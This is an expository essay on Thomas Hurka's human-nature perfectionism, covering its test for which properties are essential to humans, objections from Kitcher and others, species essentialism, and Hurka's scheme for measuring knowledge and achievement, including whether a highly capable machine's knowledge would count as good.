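# Does perfectionism based on human nature apply to beings that are not human?

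## Perfectionism and the question of who it covers

Perfectionism, in moral philosophy, is the view that certain states, such as knowledge and achievement, are good whether or not anyone desires or enjoys them. In his encyclopedia article *Perfectionism*, Thomas Hurka (2021) distinguishes this view from perfectionism in the everyday sense of fussing over details. Its adherents include Plato, Aristotle, Thomas Aquinas, Leibniz, Marx and Nietzsche. Some ranked philosophical or religious knowledge highest, others political achievement or the making of art, and others moral virtue.

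The view has two main rivals. Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good in itself, and desire theorists hold that a person's good consists in getting what that person wants. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, illustrates the difference between them with Freud, who refused painkillers at the end of his life so that he could think clearly. If the drugs would have given Freud a better balance of pleasure over pain, a hedonist must say that he chose wrongly. A desire theorist can approve of the choice, but only because Freud preferred a clear mind. On that theory, the drugs would have been better for him if he had preferred them. A perfectionist thinks that the clear thinking had value either way. A perfectionist can also count pleasure as a good, as G. E. Moore did, alongside love and the appreciation of beauty.

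### Two forms of perfectionism

Perfectionists also disagree about why knowledge or achievement is good. Human-nature perfectionism is the view that these states are good because they develop human nature, while objective-goods perfectionism is the view that they are good in themselves, with no appeal to human nature. Both names come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007). Hurka draws much the same distinction between a "narrower" and a "broad" sense of perfectionism.

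Suppose a physicist comes to understand why the tides follow the moon. Human-nature and objective-goods perfectionists both count her understanding as a good, and they may agree on how great a good it is. Human-nature perfectionists explain its value by saying that reason is part of what makes her human and that she has developed it to a high degree. Objective-goods perfectionists say that understanding is one of the things worth having, and their explanation doesn't depend on her being human.

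The appeal to human nature unifies perfectionism's list of goods. As Hurka describes it, a single ideal generates the whole list once one knows what human nature contains. Philosophers applied this same ideal with different accounts of human nature (Aristotle's centred on reason, Marx's on productive, cooperative labour, and Nietzsche's on a will to power). But human-nature perfectionists need an account that yields plausible goods and also explains why they are good, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports doubts that any such account exists. Objective-goods perfectionists do not need a theory of human nature, but they do have to explain why understanding the tides belongs on the list and, for example, counting blades of grass does not.

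Some perfectionist judgements are not about human lives. For example, some people think that parts of the natural world would have value even if no human had ever existed, a view the encyclopedia classes as "nonhumanistic" perfectionism. So the idea of an objective good is not itself limited to humans. Human-nature perfectionism seems limited to humans because of the words "human nature", and whether it is depends largely on what those words mean.

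### Essential properties

Hurka understands human nature in terms of essential properties, which are properties that a thing of a given kind could not lack and still be of that kind. For example, water can freeze or turn to steam and still be water, so being liquid is not essential to it. But a liquid with a different chemical make-up would not be water, even if it looked and tasted the same and filled the lakes, so being H2O is essential to water.

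In the middle of the twentieth century, many analytic philosophers thought that talk of essences was confused. W. V. Quine gave the example of someone who is both a mathematician and a cyclist. We might say that mathematicians are necessarily rational but not necessarily two-legged, and that cyclists are necessarily two-legged but not necessarily rational, so it is unclear which of these traits this person has necessarily. Quine concluded that necessity depends on how we describe a thing, so the thing itself has no essence.

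In his 1970 lectures, later published as *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke argued that a word like "gold" stands for a certain kind of stuff, not for whatever fits a description such as "heavy yellow metal". People could point to this stuff long before they knew its structure. When chemists found that its atomic number is 79, they discovered, on Kripke's account, a property that gold could not lack, however anyone describes it. Kripke persuaded many philosophers that science could discover essences, when many had supposed that one learns necessary truths only by reflecting on the meanings of words. In the theory of kinds that grew out of this work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* explains, an essence determines which things belong to a kind and explains why they typically look and behave as they do. The atomic number of gold, for example, accounts for its yellow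 colour. Kripke assumed that tigers, too, have some internal structure that makes them grow into striped, carnivorous quadrupeds.

A property can be essential to one kind of thing and also belong to others. Protons, for example, are essential to both gold and lead. So if the capacity for reason is essential to humans, it does not follow that only humans have it.

Living species are a harder case than metals, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that because species are products of evolutionary history, there are serious problems with the claim that every member has some inner feature that makes it a member. Anyone who claims that humans have an essence has to address these problems. By Hurka's test, human nature consists of the properties that are essential to humans and conditioned on their being living things.

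### A good life and well-being

"A good life" can mean a life high in well-being, which is what is good for the one who lives it, or a life that is excellent, or good in itself. The two can differ. A doctor who stays in a plague city, saves hundreds of patients and wrecks her own health may lead an excellent life even though her well-being suffers greatly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy characterises perfectionism by the broader notion of excellence to allow for sacrifices like hers.

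Many perfectionists still write about well-being. In *Prudential Perfectionism*, Dorsey begins by observing that what is good for his cat (frisky play, catching birds) is very different from what is good for him, and looks for a perfectionist explanation of the difference. In *Well-Being and Virtue*, Haybron objects that perfectionism about well-being owes much of its appeal to a failure to distinguish well-being from the good life. This objection does not apply to Hurka, who, as the philosophy index PhilPapers notes, takes perfectionism to be a theory of the objectively good life.

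Hurka (2020) doubts that ethics needs a separate concept of well-being. In *Against 'Good For'/'Well-Being', for 'Simply Good'*, he compares two arguments that we ought to promote only pleasure. The first has three premises: we ought to promote what is simply good, only what is good for individuals is simply good, and only pleasure is good for individuals. The second replaces the last two premises with the claim that only pleasure is simply good. Both arguments reach the same conclusion, which suggests that the concept of "good for" adds nothing.

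A defender of the concept of "good for you" can reply that a thing is good for you only if it stands in some special relation to you, such as suiting your nature or answering to your attitudes. Hurka argues that the same relation could just as well be what makes the thing simply good. The defender could instead say that the value itself, and not only its basis, is somehow "for you", but Hurka finds this claim mysterious. L. W. Sumner had earlier defended the opposite position, distinguishing being a good specimen of one's kind from having one's life go well from one's own point of view.

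This dispute bears on beings whose inner lives we know little about. Hurka remarks that although we say regular oil changes are good for a car, nobody infers that the car has well-being in the philosophers' sense. On his approach, one can ask whether a being's states are excellent without first settling whether it has well-being.

### From Aristotle to Hurka

Human-nature perfectionism goes back to an argument in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. A flute player has a function, and a good flute player performs it well. Aristotle asks whether a human being, simply as a human being, also has a function. He rules out nutrition and growth, which plants share, and perception, which horses and oxen share. That leaves activity of the soul in accord with reason, and he concludes that the human good consists in carrying on that activity well. Aristotle is looking for what sets humans apart from plants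 and animals, whereas Hurka looks for what no human could lack. Aquinas, Spinoza, Marx and the Victorian philosopher T. H. Green all connected the human good with the development of human nature, but they gave very different accounts of that nature. By the 1970s, few analytic philosophers were discussing the idea.

In his memoir *On Normative Ethics*, Hurka describes coming to perfectionism indirectly, through a 1975 seminar on utilitarianism at Toronto taught by Sumner, later his opponent over well-being. The reading list included two non-utilitarians, Moore and W. D. Ross, whose clarity impressed him. When he went on to Oxford, he planned "to put old perfectionist wine in new bottles" by using the same analytic methods to defend a view he had met in Aristotle, Leibniz and Hegel, which he at first called "self-realizationist". Kripke's account of essential properties seemed suited to the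 task.

Two theses led eventually to Hurka's book *Perfectionism* (1993), in which he calls his account of human nature "the Aristotelian theory". In *Perfectionism and Dignity*, Gilabert summarises its three parts as certain physical capacities, theoretical rationality and practical rationality. Physical perfection is the developed functioning of the body, seen in health and athletic ability. Theoretical rationality is the capacity to form sophisticated, well-grounded beliefs, and people develop it most fully in knowledge and understanding. Practical rationality is the capacity to form sophisticated intentions and act on them, and its fullest development is achievement. Only three chapters of the book deal with human nature. Hurka says the other eight set out a theory of these goods that one could defend without appealing to human nature. This became more important to him later, when he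 grew sceptical of that appeal.

While writing the theses, he took a long time to see that a perfectionist can tell each person to promote the development of everyone's nature, not just their own. The mature theory has this form. According to Haji (2010), in *Consequentialist Perfectionism*, its basic principle is that we should promote the greatest development of the nature of all humans.

### The question of scope

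"All humans" is a claim about scope, the set of beings whose excellence a theory counts. The claim is easy to overlook while humans are the only beings we know of that do physics or plan a career. But it would matter if a machine knew and achieved more than any human. Such a machine might understand the physical world more deeply than all our scientists together, and carry out projects that run for a century and depend on thousands of smaller successes. If we grant for now that these are real knowledge and real achievement, which is open to dispute, are they good in the way that the physicist's understanding of the tides is good?

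An objective-goods perfectionist can easily say yes, since that explanation of the physicist's case didn't mention her species, though someone might hold that knowledge is good in itself but only in a human life. The human-nature perfectionist has more difficulty, because on this view the physicist's understanding was good because it developed human nature, and the machine has no human nature to develop. But on Hurka's account, the properties that make up human nature include theoretical and practical rationality, and the machine appears to have both.

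Philosophers have already extended perfectionism beyond humans in more than one way. Perfectionism holds that the human good lies in developing human nature, and Hurka observes that people often generalize this idea to any natural thing. A machine is a doubtful example of a natural thing, however, since Aristotle contrasted what is natural with the products of craft. For well-being, Dorsey proposes replacing the category "human" with the wider category "valuer".

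A perfectionism that starts from human nature allows three answers about the machine. If the theory covers only humans, the machine's knowledge and achievements fall outside its scope, however great they are. If each kind of being has its own standard (a kind-relative standard), the machine does well to the extent that it develops the characteristics of its kind, as a cat does well by being good at what cats do. If one standard covers every rational being (a species-neutral standard), the machine's knowledge and achievements count on the same scale as the physicist's and rank higher.

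## How Hurka decides what belongs to human nature

To arrive at his three properties, Hurka first looks for a test of whether a property belongs to human nature, then asks which properties pass it. He considers four tests. The first identifies human nature with the properties distinctive of humans, the second with those essential to humans, and the third with those that are both. He accepts only the fourth, which requires a property to be essential to humans and to meet a condition about life.

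### Four tests

A property is distinctive of humans if all humans have it and nothing else does. Aristotle relied on something like this test when he set aside growth and perception because plants or animals share them. But reason is not the only thing that might set humans apart. Bernard Williams pointed out in *Morality* (1972) that someone who looked without preconceptions for the differences between humans and other animals could just as well settle on making fire, or on killing things for fun. A perfectionist who used this test would have to say that making more fires improves a person's life. Gilabert adds that humans may be the only beings that deliberately torment one another psychologically, and nobody thinks this cruelty is worth perfecting.

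The test also leaves out too much. Horses have hearts, so having a healthy heart could not be part of human physical perfection. Fletcher points out in *Perfectionist Theories of Well-Being* that if humans turned out to have no capacity unique to them, there would be no human nature at all by this test.

Another difficulty is that whether a property is distinctive depends on what else exists. If astronomers discovered a planet whose inhabitants prove theorems and argue about politics, we would learn that reason is not distinctive of humans. A perfectionist who relied on this test would then have to conclude that reasoning well had never been part of the human good. Gilabert, citing Robert Nozick, thinks that conclusion would be odd. A physicist's understanding of the tides is worth no less because someone on another planet understands tides too. Bradford (2016), citing Hurka, says in *Problems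 for Perfectionism* that perfectionists have very little reason to insist on capacities unique to humans.

Hurka rejects distinctiveness as a requirement, so a property can belong to human nature even if other beings have it. Reason is still part of our nature even if aliens or machines can reason. It doesn't follow that their reasoning has value on Hurka's theory, since a perfectionist could consistently hold that only the development of reason in humans is good.

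Human nature could be defined as the properties essential to humans. Making fire would not count, because a human who cannot make fire is still human. Discovering alien mathematicians would not change what counts, because whether a property is essential to humans doesn't depend on who else has it. But some essential properties are not worth developing, such as being identical with oneself and occupying space. Self-identity doesn't come in degrees, so nobody could develop it. People can occupy more or less space, but taking up more does not make their lives better. Gilabert's example of an essential property not worth developing is the ability to block the sun from someone else's view.

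One could remove these trivial properties by requiring that a property be both essential to humans and distinctive of them. Stones are self-identical and occupy space, so neither property would then belong to human nature. But this combined test would again exclude reason if aliens had it. It would also exclude most bodily functions, which humans share with other mammals, and so leave Hurka's account without physical perfection. The properties that remained might be no use to a perfectionist. For example, descent from the first humans may well be both essential and unique to humans, but nobody can develop it.

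Hurka keeps the requirement of essence but replaces distinctiveness with a condition about life. Under his essence-and-life test, human nature consists of the properties that are essential to humans and conditioned on their being living things. Self-identity, occupying space and blocking the sun fail the test because humans have these properties simply as objects, as a stone does. The functioning of the heart and lungs can pass, even though horses also have hearts and lungs, because the test allows other living things to share a property.

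"Conditioned on their being living things" could mean two things, however. On a strict reading, a property is conditioned on life if nothing could have it without being alive. On a looser reading, it is enough that humans have the property by being alive in the way they are, whatever is true of other things. Fletcher's paraphrase, on which Hurka's criterion concerns the properties that all humans have "as living things", fits the looser reading. Both readings give the same results for hearts and occupying space, but they would give different results for reason if something that isn't alive, such as a machine, could reason. On the strict reading, the mere possibility of such a thing would exclude reason from human nature. This is very similar to the problem with distinctiveness, which made human nature depend on other beings, so the looser reading seems to suit Hurka's purposes better.

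### How to discover an essence

Hurka uses two methods to find out which properties are essential to humans. One is a type of thought experiment that Kripke used, in which we imagine something that lacks a property and ask whether it would still belong to a given kind. Someone could obviously be human without being able to swim. It is harder to accept that something could be human if it never had a body, or never had any capacity to form a belief or carry out an intention. Hurka takes such judgements as evidence that a body and rationality are essential to humans.

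The other method is to look at explanations. A property is likely to be essential to humans if it is central to the best explanations of what they are like and how they behave, just as the atomic number of gold explains its other features. We explain why a woman leaves work early, for example, by saying that she believes her daughter's school closes at three and intends to collect her. We explain boiling an egg or building a cathedral in the same way, by mentioning what the person believes and intends. People form these beliefs through theoretical rationality and these intentions through practical rationality. To explain how people breathe, move and recover from illness, we have to mention the body's organs and systems, which make up the physical part of human nature.

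Hurka started from a moral principle, that it is good to develop whatever properties human nature turns out to involve, and used claims about essences to fill in its content. Those claims do not by themselves show that anything is good. Hurka says that, unlike many defenders of similar ideas, he did not try to derive the human good directly from non-evaluative facts about human nature. It would therefore be a mistake to object that he did.

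The three properties also don't settle every detail of what is good. *Perfection and Success*, by von Kriegstein, observes that Hurka defends knowledge as the most valuable of several plausible interpretations of exercising theoretical rationality to a high degree, not as the only one. Von Kriegstein thinks there is a gap here. Suppose two detectives exercise their rationality equally well, but someone has planted false evidence in one of their cases. That detective ends up with a false belief, while the other ends up with knowledge. If what matters is developing and exercising a capacity, it is unclear why the second detective's belief should be worth more. Von Kriegstein makes the same point about achievement, since a well-planned and determined effort can fail through bad luck.

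The method of explanation is also less decisive than it first appears, because people's actions can be explained in many ways. The woman's early departure has a physiological explanation in terms of nerves and muscles, and an evolutionary biologist might explain why parents look after their children at all. People also act from envy or a wish for status. Someone who uses explanation to find the human essence therefore needs a reason to think that explanations by rational belief and intention are the best ones. Hurka discusses this worry about "wrong explanations" in the book, but he has since come to doubt that a dispassionate examination of our best explanations of human behaviour picks out all and only the properties worth developing. For example, he thinks the human-nature framework cannot accommodate the good of virtue, which he understands as having fitting attitudes to good and evil,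 such as wanting other people to be happy.

### The wrong-properties objection

Critics have long suspected that any descriptive account of human nature will include properties that aren't worth developing, which is known as the wrong-properties objection. The essence-and-life test excludes the simplest examples, such as occupying space, but it may leave others. For instance, if being warm-blooded is essential to humans, the capacity to suffer hypothermia may be too, even though getting dangerously cold doesn't improve anyone's life. The condition about life doesn't exclude this capacity, because a stone cannot suffer hypothermia.

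A perfectionist could respond by adjusting the account of human nature until the bad examples disappear. Dale Dorsey argued in "Three Arguments for Perfectionism" (2010) that our readiness to do this suggests we were never much drawn to the idea that a good life develops human nature, only to particular goods such as knowledge. When a moral principle has real appeal, we feel some pressure to accept even its surprising consequences. Many people feel this about the principle that we should save as many lives as possible, for example, even when following it would mean killing one person to save five. If the perfectionist idea had the same kind of appeal, then on learning that some silly property belongs to human nature, we would be at least slightly tempted to think it worth developing, but we aren't tempted at all.

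Bradford replies by distinguishing the general perfectionist claim from particular accounts of what human nature contains. If an account includes a silly property, we can reject the account and keep the general claim. We feel no pressure to value the property because we don't really believe it belongs to human nature as perfectionists understand it. She concedes that if every possible account failed, this would be good evidence against the general claim too. She thinks the capacity to suffer hypothermia would almost certainly not be on the list of properties that make up human nature, largely because hypothermia leads to death, which is in tension with the other properties on the list.

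The distinction is fair, and it shows that a few bad examples cannot refute perfectionism. The treatment of hypothermia is less convincing as a defence of Hurka, because his test requires only that a property be essential and conditioned on life, not that it fit well with the others. One could add that requirement, but Bradford expects the properties to fit together because they are supposed to make for a good life. We would then be using a judgement about what makes a life good to help decide what human nature is.

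If perfectionists make such judgements at every stage, they seem to be arguing in a circle. They would be saying that knowledge is good because it develops human nature, while counting the capacity for knowledge as part of human nature because knowledge is good. Von Kriegstein thinks that how serious this problem is depends on why someone accepts perfectionism. Some perfectionists argue indirectly, by pointing out that the theory unifies a plausible list of goods. If they adjusted their account of human nature until it produced that list, the match is no evidence for the theory. Others argue directly that developing human nature is good, and they can adjust the details more freely because they have independent grounds for the principle. Von Kriegstein classes Hurka's defence of perfectionism as direct.

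Gilabert argues that the charge of circularity is partly a confusion. A doctor can use a fever as evidence of an infection while holding that the infection explains the fever. Similarly, our judgements about a good life could be evidence of which human capacities matter, while those capacities explain why the life is good. But he also thinks that once we select capacities by their value, it no longer matters whether they belong to human nature. He asks whether we might have reason to give ourselves the night vision of cats or the sonar of dolphins. If we might, a capacity can be worth having even though it is not part of the human essence. Hurka tries to refine the idea of human nature to exclude the wrong properties, while Gilabert proposes to give up the idea and speak only of valuable capacities.

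Even if Hurka could complete his refinement, he would still face what Bradford calls "the deep problem", which is that perfectionists have no satisfying account of why developing the human essence should be valuable. Bradford answers that every theory of well-being faces a similar puzzle. Hedonists, for example, have trouble explaining why pleasure is good. This answer puts perfectionists in the same position as their rivals, but it gives no reason to prefer Hurka's principle to Gilabert's, which also starts from the value of certain capacities.

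### Kitcher's argument

Philip Kitcher (1999), in *Essence and perfection*, draws a broader conclusion from these difficulties, using Hurka's theory as a test case for objectivism, the view that some things are good whatever anyone thinks of them. Byron (2000), in *Virtue and the Reductivist Challenge*, summarises Kitcher's argument: objectivist theories must take a certain explanatory form, but they fail on their own terms if they do, so objectivism cannot be satisfactory. The explanation must be reductive, which means it must show what makes things good without relying on prior judgements about which things are good. Human-nature perfectionism looks ideally suited to providing such an explanation, since claims about essences are supposed to be descriptive. If even this theory fails, Kitcher sees little hope for other objectivist theories.

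Part of the case against Hurka consists of counterexamples. Gilabert reports that Kitcher describes individuals who lack the physical or rational capacities on Hurka's list but whom we would still call human. A child with a severe brain abnormality may never be able to form a plan, yet her parents and doctors have no doubt that she is human. If they are right, practical rationality is not an essential property of humans. A perfectionist could weaken the requirement so that the child meets it, perhaps by counting any mental activity as rationality. But the weaker the requirement, the less it resembles the capacity that people develop in science or in building cathedrals.

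Hurka holds that such individuals are "almost-human". He says we can recognise additional norms for responding to them, based on the features they share with other people. Gilabert finds the label distasteful and thinks the detour unnecessary. The label also conflicts with ordinary usage and with the thought experiments that were supposed to reveal the human essence. If most people who consider the child's case judge that she is human, that should count against Hurka under a method that relies on such judgements.

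Byron notes that Kitcher qualifies his premises and conclusion, which makes his arguments more nuanced than a short summary suggests. But Byron also says that the shortcomings of Hurka's theory surely don't show that objectivism fails. This seems right, because an objective-goods perfectionist can agree with everything Kitcher says about essences and still hold that knowledge is good. Kitcher would need to show that this perfectionist must also give a reductive explanation, and Hurka now rejects that demand. Hurka thinks that attempts to justify moral judgements on a quite different basis rarely if ever succeed, and that moral philosophers do better to look for general principles close to the judgements themselves. This position may protect objectivism from Kitcher's argument, but it doesn't help to show that reason is essential to humans.

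### What makes an organism human

The child's case raises the question of what makes someone human, if not reason. Most philosophers of biology say it is ancestry. Kronfeldner, Roughley and Toepfer (2014), in *Recent Work on Human Nature*, explain this by comparing species with chemical elements. Any atom with 79 protons is gold, even if it formed in a distant star and has no connection to gold on Earth. But the members of a species belong together because they are related by descent. They need not all share any particular trait, since some humans cannot walk upright and others have no language. Their genes vary too, and no single gene is found in every member of a species and in nothing else.

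If ancestry alone makes an organism human, Hurka's theory has a serious problem. Reason would not be an essential property of humans, because a being with the right ancestry could lack it and still be human. The same goes for most of the physical capacities on Hurka's list. All humans would instead have to share a place in a line of descent. This property might pass the essence-and-life test, since only living things have ancestors in the relevant sense. But nobody can develop it, so a perfectionist could not build an ideal of a good life on it.

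A machine could not share this essence, however intelligent it was, because it does not descend from human parents. An alien that happened to resemble us molecule for molecule could not share it either. But the physicist would have no advantage over the machine, because reason would not be part of this essence and her understanding of the tides would not develop it.

Michael Devitt is one of the few philosophers who still defend a more traditional view of species. In *Defending Intrinsic Biological Essentialism* (2021), he accepts that ancestry is part of what makes an organism a member of its species, but argues that something inside the organism, mostly genetic, is part of it too. His main argument is that biologists explain an animal's stripes by saying it is a tiger. He thinks this could not explain how the animal comes to have stripes if being a tiger were only a matter of having tiger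 ancestors. The explanation requires some underlying structure in the animal that produces stripes as it grows up in a normal environment. History can answer the separate question of how tigers came to have this structure.

Devitt also appeals to the way biologists classify animals. Some biologists regarded all African elephants as one species until genetic studies found a deep division between forest and savannah elephants, and the researchers concluded that there were two. Devitt takes this as evidence that biologists tie a species to an underlying genetic structure. This evidence isn't conclusive, because genetic differences also indicate that two populations have long had separate histories. Someone who defines species by ancestry would therefore also expect biologists to use genetic tests.

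Kronfeldner and her co-authors reject the argument from explanation because they think shared ancestry can explain why members of a species resemble one another, even if they have no essence in common. Devitt can reply that ancestry affects a tiger's stripes only through what the tiger inherits. This is true of each tiger, but it doesn't show that all tigers inherit the same structure, or that an animal without that structure wouldn't be a tiger. Devitt accepts that it is an empirical hypothesis that tigers share a structure. He also points out that they can differ in most of their genes as long as they share the part that produces their characteristic features.

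Devitt also argues that his opponents confuse the question of what makes a group of organisms a species, as opposed to a subspecies or a genus, with the question of what makes an organism a member of a particular species, such as the domestic dog. According to Devitt, when biologists define species as, say, populations that don't interbreed with others, they answer only the question about groups, so their definitions leave room for an inner essence of dogs.

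*Does the anti-essentialist consensus about species rest on a mistake?* replies directly to this argument. It accepts that the two questions are different, and that biologists' definitions mainly concern groups, but denies that the consensus depends on confusing the questions. Despite their differences, the definitions all describe a species as a separately evolving lineage, which implies that its members are related by descent. This makes it hard to claim that the definitions have no bearing on membership. But requiring common descent doesn't by itself rule out requiring certain genes as well, so Devitt's opponents also have to show that descent is enough.

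Even if Devitt is right, his view doesn't give Hurka what he needs. Devitt's essence is an underlying structure that causes an organism's typical features, and reason would be one of those features. The essence would explain reason, much as the essence of gold explains its yellow colour, but reason would not itself be the essence. A child who had human genes and ancestry but never became able to reason, because of an injury before birth, would be fully human on Devitt's account. She would have the capacity for reason at most in the very thin sense that her genes would have produced it in normal conditions, and it's not clear that the physicist develops her own genes by studying the tides. A machine has neither human ancestors nor human genes, so it would lack both parts of the essence.

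Hurka's theory works only if "human" means something other than membership of a biological species, or if membership requires more than biologists usually suppose. His remark about the almost-human suggests that he thinks of humans as a kind defined at least partly by their capacities. He might say, for example, that a human must have human ancestors, a functioning human body and the capacity to reason. Reason would then be essential to humans. Other beings could also have it, but a machine that did would not be human. If Hurka includes reason in the definition because it is important to a good life, however, he faces the circularity objection again. If he includes it because it is what we mean by "human", he has to explain why we call the child human.

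He could also drop the requirement that human nature consist of properties that no human could lack. Kronfeldner and her co-authors describe several replacements for this traditional idea. Edouard Machery counts as human nature the traits that are typical of humans and that evolved, whether or not other animals have them. Others reserve the term for whatever explains the typical features of human life, such as the capacity to share goals and intentions, which the psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks underlies human communication and culture. Among perfectionists, George Sher appeals to capacities that are nearly universal and nearly inevitable in human activity. Reason plausibly belongs to human nature in each of these senses, and the child with a brain abnormality is not a counterexample, because she can be human without having every typical human trait.

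The traits typical of humans can change. If humans gradually lost interest in inquiry and their capacity for it declined over thousands of generations, sophisticated reasoning might no longer be typical. A perfectionist who based the human good on typical traits would then have to say that such reasoning was no longer part of it. Hurka's appeal to essence was meant to rule this out, since a trait that no human could lack cannot become rare among humans.

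## How Hurka measures excellence

Even if Hurka is right about which properties make up human nature, a perfectionist still needs to know what counts as developing them more or less. A physicist who works out why the tides follow the moon and a man who counts the blades of grass on his lawn both form well-grounded beliefs, but few people would say that the two develop their theoretical rationality equally. In *Perfectionism*, Hurka proposed a way to measure the difference, and he revised it about thirty years later in his Uehiro Lectures at Oxford. There he treats knowledge and achievement as good in themselves, without deriving their value from human nature, but the measure is much the same.

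In both versions, the value of a person's knowledge depends on how many things she knows and on the quality of each piece of knowledge. The value of her achievements also depends on their number and quality. Hurka (2024) points out in the second lecture that hedonists similarly consider both how many pleasures someone has and how intense they are.

### What counts as knowledge or achievement

In the first lecture, Hurka (2024) says that a belief counts as knowledge only if it is true and the person holds it because her evidence makes it highly probable. Some philosophers say instead that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Hurka objects that a good thermometer also gives reliably accurate readings, and the world is hardly better for containing thermometers. Someone who responds to evidence exercises rationality, because she believes what she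 has reason to believe, and for that reason.

Truth and justification are not enough for knowledge. In a famous example from Edmund Gettier, you have strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and you infer that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones turns out not to own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Your belief is justified and true, yet it doesn't seem to be knowledge. According to Hurka, this is because Brown's location makes the belief true but has nothing to do with your evidence. If you believe there is a sheep in a field because you see one, however, the sheep both makes your belief true and causes the experience that justifies it.

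Achievement parallels knowledge, except that a person makes the world match a goal in her mind instead of her mind coming to match the world. She has to pursue the goal competently and succeed because of her competence. Her success need not have been likely. An Olympic sprinter with two equally fast rivals may have only a 30 per cent chance of winning even at her best, but winning would surely be an achievement. Hurka therefore asks whether a person chose means whose chance of success was close to the best available to her. He adds that the chance must not be tiny, because winning a lottery is not an achievement, even though buying a ticket is the best way to win one.

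Beliefs and efforts that meet only some of these conditions still have some value. Hurka tentatively holds that a scientist who carefully builds a false theory from her evidence has done better than one who guesses the truth. The detective from the last section who was misled by planted evidence would therefore get partial credit for reasoning well. The detective who was not misled would get more, because truth and justification are worth more when one helps to explain the other. Hurka takes this idea from Moore, who held that a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts.

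This ranks the two detectives but doesn't explain why a connection with the facts should count as a further development of reason. Von Kriegstein (2024) concludes that human-nature perfectionism cannot account for the value of knowledge and achievement. The objection is weaker against the lectures, where Hurka can simply say that a mind rationally connected to the world is a good thing.

### Extent and dominance

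Counting what a person knows is hard, because anyone who knows that it is raining also knows that it is not the case that it isn't raining, and we could go on adding such truths forever. Hurka suggests sorting truths into a large but finite number of kinds, and giving little or no value to further truths of a kind that someone already knows. The sorting reflects a judgement that it is better to know a variety of things, and Hurka doesn't claim that the kinds are found in nature.

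Hurka recalls a job interview at Harvard where the discussion turned to whether it is good in itself to know the number of grains of sand on the beach at Coney Island. He now says it is, but that the value is so small that almost anything else would be a better use of one's time. If knowledge below some threshold had no value, a great many items just below it would together be worth less than a single item just above it, which Hurka finds hard to accept.

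On this account, some knowledge is better because it is more general. W. D. Ross had said something similar, but Hurka thinks Ross conflated two senses of "generality". Hurka calls them extent and dominance in the book, and intrinsic and relative generality in the lectures.

A truth has greater extent the more objects, times and places it concerns. The laws of motion apply to every object everywhere, so they have greater extent than a truth about how many blades of grass are on one lawn at one time. Hurka says that each increase in extent adds less value than the one before, up to a limit, because if value grew in proportion to extent, knowing one scientific law would be worth vastly more than knowing any particular fact.

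A truth's dominance is the number of other truths that a person has used it to explain. Someone who memorises a law of physics and never applies it has knowledge with great extent but no dominance. Knowledge can also have little extent but high dominance. Hurka once came across a pond north of Toronto that university biologists were studying. Their subject was very small, but they could explain how changes in water temperature affected one species after another. He suspects that dominance matters more than extent, though he is not sure how much weight either should have.

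To show the value of knowledge in which some truths explain others, Hurka gives each truth one point for itself and one more for every truth that it explains, directly or indirectly. Suppose a student uses the law of gravitation to explain two generalisations, one about falling objects and one about the orbits of the planets. She then uses each generalisation to explain two particular facts, such as how long a stone took to hit the ground or where Mars was last night. The law scores 7, each generalisation 3 and each fact 1. The numbers are only illustrative, and Hurka describes the scheme as the most simple-minded one available.

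| What the student knows | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Seven unrelated truths | 7 × 1 | 7 |
| One truth that explains six others | 7 + (6 × 1) | 13 |
| One law, two generalisations and four facts | 7 + (2 × 3) + (4 × 1) | 17 |

In each case the student knows seven truths, but she understands more when she sees how they are connected. The scheme also covers false beliefs. If her belief in the law is false and she had no good evidence for it, the law scores nothing, but her other six beliefs still score 10 points in total. If she had good evidence, and if a justified false belief is worth half as much as knowledge, the law scores 3.5 and the total is 13.5. So a scientist still scores points if later researchers refute her most fundamental theory.

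The simple scheme has at least one odd result. If seven truths formed a single chain, each explaining the next, their scores would run from 7 down to 1 and add up to 28. The chain would score higher than the student's system, even though her law brings together falling stones and planets. One of Hurka's refinements might correct this. He gives more value to a truth that explains facts of different kinds, since many people think that the greatest intellectual advances unify subjects that had seemed separate. He also gives more value to precise knowledge, so it is better to know that objects near the Earth's surface accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared than to know that the figure is between 8 and 12.

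### Goals and the means to them

Hurka measures practical rationality in a similar way. A goal has greater extent the more times, places and objects it involves, and Hurka thinks the number of people may matter especially. This could explain why Aristotle thought the active life was political, since political leaders pursue goals that include many people. This measure also gives value to continuing a tradition that others began and others will carry on.

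A goal's dominance is the number of other goals that a person achieves as means to it. Suppose a woman opens a restaurant by raising money and hiring a chef, and achieves two smaller goals as means to each of these. If we score her seven goals in the same way as the student's seven truths, the total is again 17. If her seven goals had been unrelated, the total would have been 7.

A goal that requires achieving many others is usually more difficult, because there are more places to fail and the person has to plan and keep track of her actions. Variety and precision add to the difficulty. An assembly-line worker may make thousands of movements to earn a day's pay, but Hurka gives them limited value because they are nearly all the same. A professional golfer achieves more by hitting the ball to within ten feet of the hole than by hitting it somewhere near the green. An amateur's ball also lands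 in some precise spot, but not because of his skill.

People pursue some goals for decades, and Hurka counts every means that a person uses over the whole project. This gives the restaurant a score of 7. If he counted only what the woman was pursuing at a given moment, and she worked on one small goal at a time, it would score 3, for the restaurant, one of its two main parts and one smaller goal. Because he counts the whole project, something she does at the end can increase the value of what she did at the beginning. It is also good, on his view, to have a long-term goal that organises much of one's life, though he thinks that a chaotic life can also contain great achievements.

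But sometimes it takes more skill to use fewer means. A tactful person may find a single remark that conveys bad news clearly without causing hurt. Hurka suggests giving extra value to an action that achieves several goals at once, but he admits he doesn't know exactly how to combine this with the value of complexity.

### Does a formal measure leave out importance?

Hurka's measure is formal, meaning that it depends on the extent of beliefs and goals and the relations between them, but not on whether their subject matter is important. In the book he argues that a theory based on rationality needs a formal measure. If knowledge is good because it develops reason, it shouldn't matter in itself whether someone reasons about stars or car engines. A person could therefore have as much understanding of 1960s pop music as a geologist has of the Earth.

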